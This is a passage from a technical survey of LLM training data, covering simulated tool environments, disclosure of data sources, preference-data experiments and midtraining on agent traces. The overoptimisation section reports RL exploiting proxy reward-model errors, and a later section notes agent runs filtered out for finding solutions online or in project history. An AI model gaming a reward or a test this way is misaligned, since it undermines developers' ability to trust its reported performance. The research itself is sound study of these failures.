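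Guo and colleagues argue that live interaction is slow, expensive and hard to run in parallel, so they use a language model to simulate the environment. Moonshot did this on a large scale for Kimi K2. It collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 invented ones, and assigned them in different combinations to thousands of simulated agents. Each task had a rubric. Language models played the users, a simulator produced the tools' replies, including occasional failures, and an AI judge kept the runs that met the rubric. This produced tens of thousands of training examples. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a similar pipeline in which each simulated task has explicit success criteria.

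Simulating a tool takes few resources, but the replies lack the outside information that a real program would supply. They come from another model, so they are limited to what that model learned and what the developer put in the prompt. If a simulated airline accepts a change that a real one would refuse, the student learns a rule that doesn't exist. Moonshot acknowledges the problem and uses real containers for coding tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes an intermediate approach, in which the agent calls real tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, so the developer doesn't have to design the tools or invent their replies.

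Recordings of people working would combine a real environment with new human decisions, but they appear in these reports mostly in indirect forms. A pull request, for example, preserves only the result of a programmer's work. Alibaba mentions "real-world trajectories" alongside synthetic ones for one of its specialist models. IQuest Research removes details that identify users from usage logs, extracts recurring patterns, and builds new tasks around those patterns.

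Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it runs RL in environments that copy real sessions in the editor and chooses tasks to match the most common uses. It also rewards some behaviours and penalises others, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. These rules serve much the same purpose as preference labels, and they apply to every run without further labelling.

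Cursor built its own coding test from its engineers' sessions with the agent. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public coding tests it is compared with, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two tests based on GitHub issues. Agents trained mainly on repaired GitHub issues may therefore get little practice with vague requests that need large changes.

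### What developers disclose about people, users and synthetic data

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) uses ten questions to examine the public documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The documents mostly explain what form the judgements took and how developers used them in fine-tuning. They contain much less about how developers chose and trained the judges, how they selected prompts and what they filtered out. Chalkidis especially criticises recent documents for not disclosing how developers collect human feedback, because this hides the workers who provide it. Readers also cannot tell whether a company has replaced its labellers with AI judges or merely stopped describing them.

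*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) makes a similar complaint about agent data. In the reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and two other models, synthetic data is central to RL for agents, but the developers did not release the datasets or detailed procedures. Some of the later reports discussed here describe the steps more fully, but another developer would still need the prompts, filters and environments to reproduce the data.

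System cards, which companies publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, tend to cover training data in a sentence or two. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists public web data, non-public third-party data, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists public web data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Both confirm that people outside the company contributed, but neither gives amounts or says which stage of training used which source.

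Two laws require developers to disclose somewhat more. The EU AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary has separate headings for scraped, licensed, user and synthetic data, and providers must state whether they trained on users' interactions with their model. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, and any personal information. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they need not say who labelled the data. A company could comply with both laws without revealing how many comparisons it collected, how often its judges agreed, or what share of its traces came from another developer's model.

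### Separating one source from the rest

Even a complete list of everything that went into training a model wouldn't show how much each part contributed. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by continuing pretraining on a large mixture of mostly code, then running a short SFT stage and RL. Kimi K2.5 scores 36.0 on Cursor's own test and Composer 2 scores 61.3, but that 25-point gain is the combined effect of all three stages. The size of a gain can also depend on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug repair in several programming languages, Composer 2 scores 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scores 65.1 when Cursor runs it and 73.0 according to Moonshot, so the gain is 8.6 points over Cursor's figure and 0.7 over Moonshot's.

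Comparisons between model generations have the same weakness. Between GLM-4.5 and *GLM-5*, Zhipu expanded midtraining, lengthened the context window and greatly increased the agent and coding data for SFT. Upstage comes closer to isolating the effect of one data source. It reports a score of 60 on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, after training on simulated traces alone and without RL aimed at agents. Measuring the effect of those traces would still require a baseline with the same amount of training on other data.

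When developers run controlled comparisons, they tend to test narrower changes than replacing web text with traces or preference pairs. Alibaba had its large coding model clean up web documents before midtraining, and the score on EvalPlus, a set of short programming problems, rose from 54.4 to 63.1. It also found that agents did better on bug repair when the same amount of training data used more tool-call formats. Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same RL, and found that lower prediction error before RL was associated with higher reward in RL.

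Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a midtraining mixture of mainly natural data, including about 600 billion tokens of repository code. Alibaba aimed to add only as much synthetic data as the model needed to perform common tasks reliably. It expects that using more would raise scores on the targeted tasks, but could make answers less varied and the model harder to adapt to other work. This is a guiding principle from engineers who build such mixtures, and it is weaker evidence than a published comparison of mixtures would be.

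## Experiments on the amount, source and quality of preference data

Preference data is easier to study in isolation than a whole training mixture, because researchers can train the same reward model on different sets of preference pairs and check which version picks better answers. Nearly all of these experiments start from an already pretrained model, so they can measure what preference data adds to web text but not how much web text it could replace.

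### Reward overoptimisation

A reward model learns from a limited number of judgements and makes mistakes, and RL rewards the language model for exploiting them. At first, answers improve as their scores rise, but past a certain point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy with RL and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

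To express the amount of optimisation, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The gain in gold score over the starting model followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

RL: d × (α − β × log d)

α determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α / (2β). With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, that is d = 2.5, which means picking from about 1,400 answers, and picking from more makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

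In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model worked like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

More preference data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while four times as many fresh comparisons gave a substantially better one. With web text, by contrast, small models gain almost as much from four passes as from fresh text. Repeating data may therefore do less to make up for a shortage of labels than for a shortage of text.

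### The return on more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied the missing formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had entered on Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and used a small Qwen model to generate 600 answers to each. They paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the gold score of the chosen answer at the best value of n.

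The results closely fit

best gain = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.21, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it to 3.55. The second step adds slightly less than the first and takes ten times as many new labels, so each of those labels is worth about one eleventh as much. Getting the same improvement again would take about 3.8 million comparisons.

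This shape comes from the mathematics of picking a winner. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so even perfect labels can only identify the best of those. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the gain grows roughly as

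√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain, so K should grow only as fast as log M. For best-of-n, a developer with ten times as many labels should pick from about ten times as many answers. Picking from more risks overoptimisation.

For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in gains, compared with 57.1% for a formula in which gains grow in proportion to M and 80.3% for one using the square root of M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for adding the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies. The same formula also fit, though slightly less closely, when the team added random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on pairs of similar quality.

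The result is harder to interpret because the number of labels and the variety of prompts grew together, from two prompts in the smallest training set to 1,000 in the largest. Extra labels on the same prompts might help less. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels, and with training of the language model itself, to future work. Diminishing returns of this kind would still explain why developers put effort into choosing which pairs to label.

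### Curated and uncurated pairs

Unlike a gold model, which applies one standard to every pair, public preference datasets combine the standards of many people and models, and adding more of them can help very little. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models in the same way on each of 39 popular public datasets and then on all of them together. The best single dataset gave an average score of 69.4 on seven benchmarks, and the pool gave 68.9. Pooling clearly didn't help, though the difference is too small to show that it did harm.

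The team, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, then collected 40 million public pairs and curated them in two stages. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and the team trained a reward model and looked for its mistakes on that set. For each mistake, software retrieved similar unchecked pairs, and language models labelled them using human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labour. The first-stage reward model and another trained only on human-checked pairs screened tens of millions more, and language models relabelled many of the pairs on which the first-stage model disagreed with the existing label. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

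An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs that passed scored 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. Experiments on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs show more clearly how much curation contributed. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

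Many of the discarded pairs had their labels backwards. When the team swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, a label that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, if the developer knows to reverse it.

Liu and colleagues also tested who should do the curating. In one round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 point, and human curation raised it by 2.3. But the human figure depends on how people worked. In a separate test that started from a score of 71.0, curation added

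- 0.4 point when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers;
- 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needed;
- 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code.

The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 point before the test, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing. The large gain came from people working with software, so crediting it to human taste alone would be misleading.

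To test whether a better reward model leads to a better language model, the team ran RL with different reward models on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which initially averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, and the new one raised it to 40.9. Poor preference data can therefore make a model worse than no preference training would.

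### Human and AI labels

RL from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labellers with a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the first direct comparison with RL from human feedback (RLHF) in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They had a large version of PaLM 2 relabel existing human-labelled pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the model tended to favour one position. Then they trained two reward models, one on each set of labels, and used them to train copies of the smallest PaLM 2. People judged the final answers.

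| Test | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful dialogue, with no detectable difference between the two models. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

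They point out that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation. The labels reflect judgement that the labelling model acquired in its own training, so they add no new human opinion. In one of their tests, the same version of the small PaLM 2 wrote answers and scored them during RL, so the labelling model knew no more than the student. People still preferred the resulting model to the starting one 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. The gain can't have come from knowledge the model lacked, which fits the elicitation view of post-training.

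Lee and colleagues found that a mixture of human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) suggests a reason. It treats AI labels as samples from a somewhat different set of preferences, so a large number of them can pull the reward model away from what people want. Using the smaller human set to correct this bias gave better results than mixing the labels.

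More recent comparisons give mixed evidence on how good AI labels are. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
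| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who could use language models and other tools, which gives an advantage to methods that combine people and models. Still, models alone had the most trouble with subjective questions, which are also the hardest to check in other ways. Lambert notes that developers now use AI judges with rubrics to extend RL to tasks without checkable answers. These include many tasks where AI judgement is least certain.

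Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, compared two Chinese preference datasets, one with about 262,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 and the other with about 17,000 labelled by people. They used each dataset to train two fine-tuned versions of each of five base models, with both DPO and RL. GPT-4o scored the answers on the benchmark AlignBench, and the models trained on the AI-labelled dataset scored higher in all 20 comparisons. But that dataset was also about 15 times as large, with different prompts and much longer answers, and GPT-4o may give higher scores to models trained on a related model's judgements. The result is useful for choosing between the two datasets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller.

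### Disagreement among judges

Jin and colleagues also had three doctoral students label 300 pairs from the AI-labelled dataset. On average, two students agreed 78% of the time, two language models agreed 93% of the time, and a student and a model agreed 83% of the time. The models agreed with the students more often than the students agreed with each other. The models may make fewer random errors while applying roughly the same standard, or they may share a preference that only some of the students have. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

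Even careful annotators sometimes disagree. Liu and colleagues describe vague requests where both answers ask for clarification and differ only in wording. Their annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. In early experiments, which the team considers too limited to be firm evidence, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as formatting. More labels of that kind would reinforce this reliance.

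Detailed criteria may help. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) extends preference pairs to agent traces. Three language models score each trace from 1 to 5 against a rubric for that kind of task, and the median score determines which trace is better. In a check with two human annotators who followed the rubrics, Cohen's kappa was between 0.71 and 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

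If chance agreement is 50%, those values mean the annotators agreed on roughly 86% to 93% of pairs. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers, who agreed on 72.6%, would have a kappa of 0.45. The comparison is loose because the pairs were different, and some traces may have been easier to tell apart. Still, the comparison suggests that people can judge long agent runs consistently when they know what to look for.

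### Preferences and pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied preferences from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of ordinary text or code, and scored each sentence or line for one unwanted property: toxic language, personal information or poor Python style. In the most successful method, conditional training, they put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line, trained the model on all of the text, and then had it write after the "good" marker. This cut the average toxicity score of its output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little or no loss of ability on other tasks.

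*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares models that had the markers for different portions of pretraining, using prompts designed to provoke bad output. Models that had the markers throughout always did better than models that had them only for the last 330 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and usually did better than models that had them for the last 1.6 billion, about half.

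These experiments did not replace any web text, because every model trained on 3.32 billion tokens of it. They also involved no new human comparisons. The scores came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker, so human judgement influenced them only through the data and rules behind those tools. The method could still reduce the need for fresh text if it let developers keep documents they now discard. Testing that would require comparing models trained on different amounts of text, and on much more than 3 billion tokens.

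Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, gave the reward model its own pretraining. In their method, POLAR, two language models continue the opening of a document from a pretraining corpus, one writing two continuations and the other writing one. The reward model learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a pair from different models. This requires no human labels, and the team generated 3.6 trillion tokens of such data with 184 language models and training checkpoints. They then fine-tuned the reward model on 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers. Once trained, the reward model scores an answer by comparing it with a good reference answer to the same prompt.

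To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained the language model InternLM3-8B with different 7-billion-parameter reward models. Before RL, InternLM3-8B averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average after RL |
|---|---|
| Trained only on the human rankings | 59.7 |
| The same, with reference answers | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR pretraining as well | 63.2 |

The human rankings alone could produce about half of the 6.7-point gain, and POLAR pretraining supplied a little over a third. Fine-tuning a 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model on the rankings also raised how often it identified the answer people preferred, from 66.3% to 74.0%. Learning to tell authors apart evidently helps prepare a model to judge quality, but it doesn't teach the model which author people prefer.

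POLAR reduces the need for human labels by using much more computation. Pretraining the larger reward model took about 160,000 GPU hours, more than DeepSeek reported for the RL that produced R1, while fine-tuning it took about eight. The reference answers for RL came from strong models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so distillation was also involved. Distillation alone doesn't explain the result, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same references left InternLM3-8B's average unchanged at 56.4. The experiment replaced human preference data with model-written continuations of web text, which is, if anything, the opposite of the substitution developers are looking for.

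Jin and colleagues gave several base models the same Chinese fine-tuning examples and then the same 262,000 preference pairs. After DPO, Qwen2.5-3B scored 5.81 on AlignBench, ahead of Gemma-2-9B at 5.16 and Llama-3.1-8B at 4.80, though the other two have nearly three times as many parameters. The researchers think Qwen did better because its pretraining included far more Chinese text. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test of pretraining data. But if the explanation is right, a large preference dataset did not make up for web text missing from the weaker models' pretraining.

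## Experiments on adding agent traces before fine-tuning

Developers have mostly used agent traces in SFT and RL, and several now add them to midtraining too. A model trained this way learns from traces at more than one stage, so its final score doesn't show how much midtraining contributed. An experiment can isolate that contribution by varying the midtraining data and keeping everything after it the same. NVIDIA published the most detailed comparisons of this kind in October 2026.

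### NVIDIA's test with and without traces

Singhal and colleagues worked mainly with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Their midtraining mixture is a tenth traces and a fifth replayed pretraining data. Most of the rest is natural software data, such as pull requests and repositories.

The 39.4 billion tokens of traces include about 30 million tool calls, in response to roughly 500,000 distinct requests. The runs cover programming, command-line work, search and general tool use, in more than ten scaffolds. NVIDIA kept its best traces for SFT and used the others for midtraining, including runs by older teacher models and runs on tasks that didn't suit post-training. Filters removed runs in which the agent found the solution online or in a project's history, stopped early, or kept inspecting the same files. They removed about 1%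 of runs in an early snapshot of the corpus.

The team midtrained two copies of one base model for 100 billion tokens each, one on the full mixture and the other on the mixture without traces. Both copies and the original base model then went through the same SFT, which ran for 100 billion tokens and used about 430,000 traces, mostly from Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved per attempt.

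| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported bugs from real Python projects, SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 from projects in other languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, midtraining on natural software data alone added 0.8 points, and including traces added another 3.0, or about 15 tasks. Both midtrained models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so about 10 billion tokens of traces improved bug repair more than the same amount of extra software data.

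Midtraining without traces lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 4.4 points, which accounts for most of the 6.6-point difference between the models trained with and without traces. The model with traces beat the original by only 2.2 points, or two tasks, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, especially on this test.

They also tried a shorter SFT stage of 33 billion tokens. With it, the model with traces scored 56.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual, slightly above the base model's 55.9 after three times as much SFT. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 57.9, below the base model's 59.7. Midtraining can therefore replace some SFT, but here 100 billion tokens of midtraining replaced at most 67 billion tokens of SFT.

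### More tokens, a larger model and other scaffolds

For the main run, the team started from a version of Lightning that could already handle long texts and continued midtraining to 500 billion tokens. Each checkpoint went through the same full supervised fine-tuning.

| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
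| 100 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200 billion | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks, came in the first 100 billion tokens. Only the score on SWE-bench Multilingual kept improving throughout. The experiments did not include a 500-billion-token run without traces, so these gains can be attributed only to the mixture as a whole.

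The midtrained agent may do better partly because it uses less text to work through a task. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent without midtraining filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) in 91 of 2,193 runs, and the midtrained agent did so in 13. The difference of 78 runs is 3.6% of the total, about as large as the 3.5-point gain, although the agent would probably have failed many of those tasks even with more room.

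Models learned some skills from natural data that they did not learn from traces. In one test, the model reads the history of changes to a file and must write out the final version exactly. Lightning got 1.3% of the files right after 10 billion tokens of midtraining on a mixture without edit histories, and 29.8% when edit histories made up half of the mixture.

The team then applied the recipe to Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has four times as many parameters. The results after full SFT were mixed.

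| Midtraining tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| 65 billion | 72.5 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 13.5 | 61.8 |
| 280 billion | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 | 64.8 |

The clearest gain was four points on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch. Scores there vary by about two points between runs, so the gain is probably real, and it was larger after short SFT. Scores on BrowseComp, which tests web search, rose by three points, but scores on SWE-bench Pro fell by 2.1 points, about twice the usual variation. Singhal and colleagues don't consider this drop a consistent effect, because it didn't occur after short SFT. They also didn't test Super without traces, so how much the traces contribute in a larger model is unknown.

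The strongest evidence for traces comes from tests in different scaffolds. The bug-repair tests above used OpenHands. The team reran SWE-bench Verified in five other scaffolds with the three 100-billion-token Lightning comparison models.

| Scaffold | No midtraining | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
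| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Switching from OpenHands to Codex lowered the model's score on the same bugs by 17.6 points without midtraining and by 2.4 points when midtraining included traces. Averaged over the six scaffolds, natural data raised the score by 1.8 points and traces raised it by another 9.9.

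The model could already fix many of these bugs in OpenHands, so much of what the traces taught seems to be how to use an unfamiliar set of tools. Some of this skill may carry over to scaffolds missing from the corpus. Midtraining with traces raised the score by an average of 15.0 points in OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code, which appear among the labels in the early snapshot, and by 10.5 in Pi and Hermes, which don't. But about 15% of the runs have a generic or unknown label, so the corpus may include Pi and Hermes too. NVIDIA also didn't test the same amount of traces from a single scaffold, which would separate the effect of variety from the effect of having traces at all.

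### Other comparisons with and without traces

Meta ran a similar test for its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for research on programming. According to *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, the test used models with 8 billion parameters. Each had the same 6 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 1 trillion tokens of midtraining on a different mixture, then SFT. The model with none of the special data in its midtraining mixture solved 14.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and adding pull requests raised this to 18.6%.

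Meta next added recordings of running Python programs, which list the values of the variables after each line. The model's score at predicting a short program's output rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its bug-repair score stayed at 18.4%. Learning to predict what code does was evidently not enough to make the model a better agent. Adding agent traces then raised the bug-repair score to 22.1%.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a third comparison, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The team converted about 10 million pull requests into 68.6 billion tokens of text arranged like an agent's work. It also had GLM-4.6 attempt real tasks in the scaffold SWE-agent, which produced about 74,000 runs and 3.1 billion tokens. Three quarters of those runs failed their tests. The team kept the failed runs for midtraining but used only the successful ones for SFT.

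The three projects measured what traces add to a midtraining mixture that already contains pull requests. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified after SFT.

| Source | Model size | Without traces | With traces | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CWM* | 8 billion | 18.4 | 22.1 | 3.7 |
| Singhal and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 60.5 | 63.5 | 3.0 |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 32 billion | 54.1 | 56.1 | 2.0 |
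| *daVinci-Dev* | 72 billion | 58.2 | 58.5 | 0.3 |

All four differences are positive, though 0.3 point is only one or two tasks. The gains shrink as total parameter count grows, but model size may not be the cause. The two Qwen models were midtrained on far fewer traces, and their SFT data repeated the successful runs, so the only traces that appeared only in midtraining were failures.

### Predicting the environment's replies

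Developers disagree on whether a model should learn to predict the environment's replies in a trace. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the training loss as

loss = −Σ mₜ log pₜ / Σ mₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives to the token at position t after reading everything before it. The mask mₜ is 1 where the model should learn to predict the token and 0 where the token is only context.

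Masking tool responses changes which tokens count toward the training loss. If 7,000 of a run's 10,000 tokens are tool responses, the agent's 3,000 tokens are all that count with masking, but only 30% of what counts without it.

Singhal and colleagues midtrained two versions of Lightning for 100 billion tokens each, one with tool responses masked and one with them unmasked. After identical SFT, the masked version solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the unmasked version 27.5%. The researchers suggest that predicting long, noisy responses may take capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. They give no score for a model with the same SFT but no midtraining, so it's unclear whether unmasked traces hurt performance or helped less than masked ones.

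Peng and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent and two universities, found almost no difference between the masked and unmasked versions. They midtrained Qwen3-14B on 30 billion tokens of general text and 10 billion tokens of traces, then applied the same SFT to each version. The unmasked version scored 53.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 35.9 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.2 and 33.9 for the masked version. The unmasked version was ahead on six of seven tests, mostly by small margins.

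Meta and the *daVinci-Dev* team also trained on tool responses, but neither reports the same run with all the responses masked. Meta trained on the responses and kept failed runs so that the model would learn how environments behave. *CWM* describes masking a random half of the responses because they were repetitive. The gain of 3.7 points shows that traces can help when the model learns from some of the responses, but not that learning from the responses caused the gain.

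The amount of trace data doesn't explain why NVIDIA and Tencent got such different results. Both used about 10 billion tokens of traces, and these made up a larger share of Tencent's mixture. Three other differences might matter.

- **Cleaning.** Tencent removed formatting noise that scaffolds had added and tidied the content of tool responses. Predicting a clean test result may teach a model something useful, while predicting a truncated log may not.
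- **Later training.** NVIDIA used an early version of its SFT recipe for this test. Even the masked version scored 37.8, far below the 63.5 that the same kind of midtraining reached with the later recipe. Stronger SFT might have reduced the gap.
- **Capacity.** Lightning uses 3 billion parameters per token and Qwen3-14B uses all 14 billion. But Tencent also trained a Qwen model that uses only 3 billion, on unmasked material made from traces, and its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 36.5 with SFT alone to 51.1. There was no masked version of that model for comparison.

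Cleaning seems the most likely of these, and it would be easy to test by rerunning NVIDIA's comparison on cleaned traces. Another option is to mask only some kinds of tool response. A developer could mask file contents, which often come from public repositories, and let the model learn to predict test results and error messages. *IQuest-Q1* describes a system that would allow this, because it sets the mask for each token instead of for everything the environment returns.

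*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the environment for a different reason, which is to generate training traces for agents. It trained a simulator of websites on 1.06 million records, including the random clicks of automated crawlers. The simulator predicts the next page from the current page and an action, so its loss covers the pages but not the actions. *WebWorld* then used the simulator to generate 8,000 traces and fine-tuned ordinary models on them. On WebArena, a test of tasks on working copies of websites, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 10.9 points and a 14-billion-parameter one by 9.2. These results suggest that predicting web pages is useful for building a practice environment, but they aren't evidence that the agent itself should learn to predict them.

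### Traces built from finished work

Real agent runs need working software, so several teams have tried to build similar data from finished work, as *daVinci-Dev* does with pull requests. Each of its pull-request documents begins with the reported problem and the complete files that the programmer later changed, followed by the edits in order. A language model adds a summary and rewrites vague notes such as "fix". The order resembles an agent's work, but the documents don't show how the programmer found those files or what happened when the tests ran.

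*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Moonshot project, split this work into separate exercises, such as finding the right file and editing it. The project midtrained Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion tokens. Roughly 80 billion of these came from repeating 20 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning and agent interactions four times. Scores rose as midtraining increased from 50 to 150 billion tokens, but that test used a fixed procedure for repairing bugs instead of an agent that chooses its own steps.

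*daVinci-Dev* compares the two approaches using the same base model and nearly the same light SFT on 0.11 billion tokens of agent runs. The model trained on rearranged pull requests scored 46.4 on SWE-bench Verified. The one trained on Kimi-Dev's mixture scored about 46.0, a number *daVinci-Dev* took from a chart. Pull requests alone therefore did as well as a mixture more than twice as large that included synthetic agent interactions.

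This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that natural software data adds little without traces. The amount of SFT may explain the difference, since a model that gets little agent training benefits more from earlier training on software changes. With light SFT, the rearranged pull requests raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.0 to 46.4. With SFT on 0.7 billion tokens of successful runs, they raised it only from 56.6 to 58.2. NVIDIA's SFT was far larger still, and natural data added just 0.8 point.

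In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model simulate the plans, reasoning and tool calls that might have produced each of about 300,000 complete repositories. To limit invention, they replaced the simulated file contents with the real ones. In a refined version, they sampled alternative reasoning steps and kept those that made the real code easier to predict. They masked the tool responses during training.

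Their experiment is close to a direct test of substitution. They trained three copies of Llama-3-8B for 20 billion tokens and varied only 12% of the data, which was raw code from the repositories for one copy, the invented traces for another and the refined traces for the third.

| Test | Raw code | Invented traces | Refined traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
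| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
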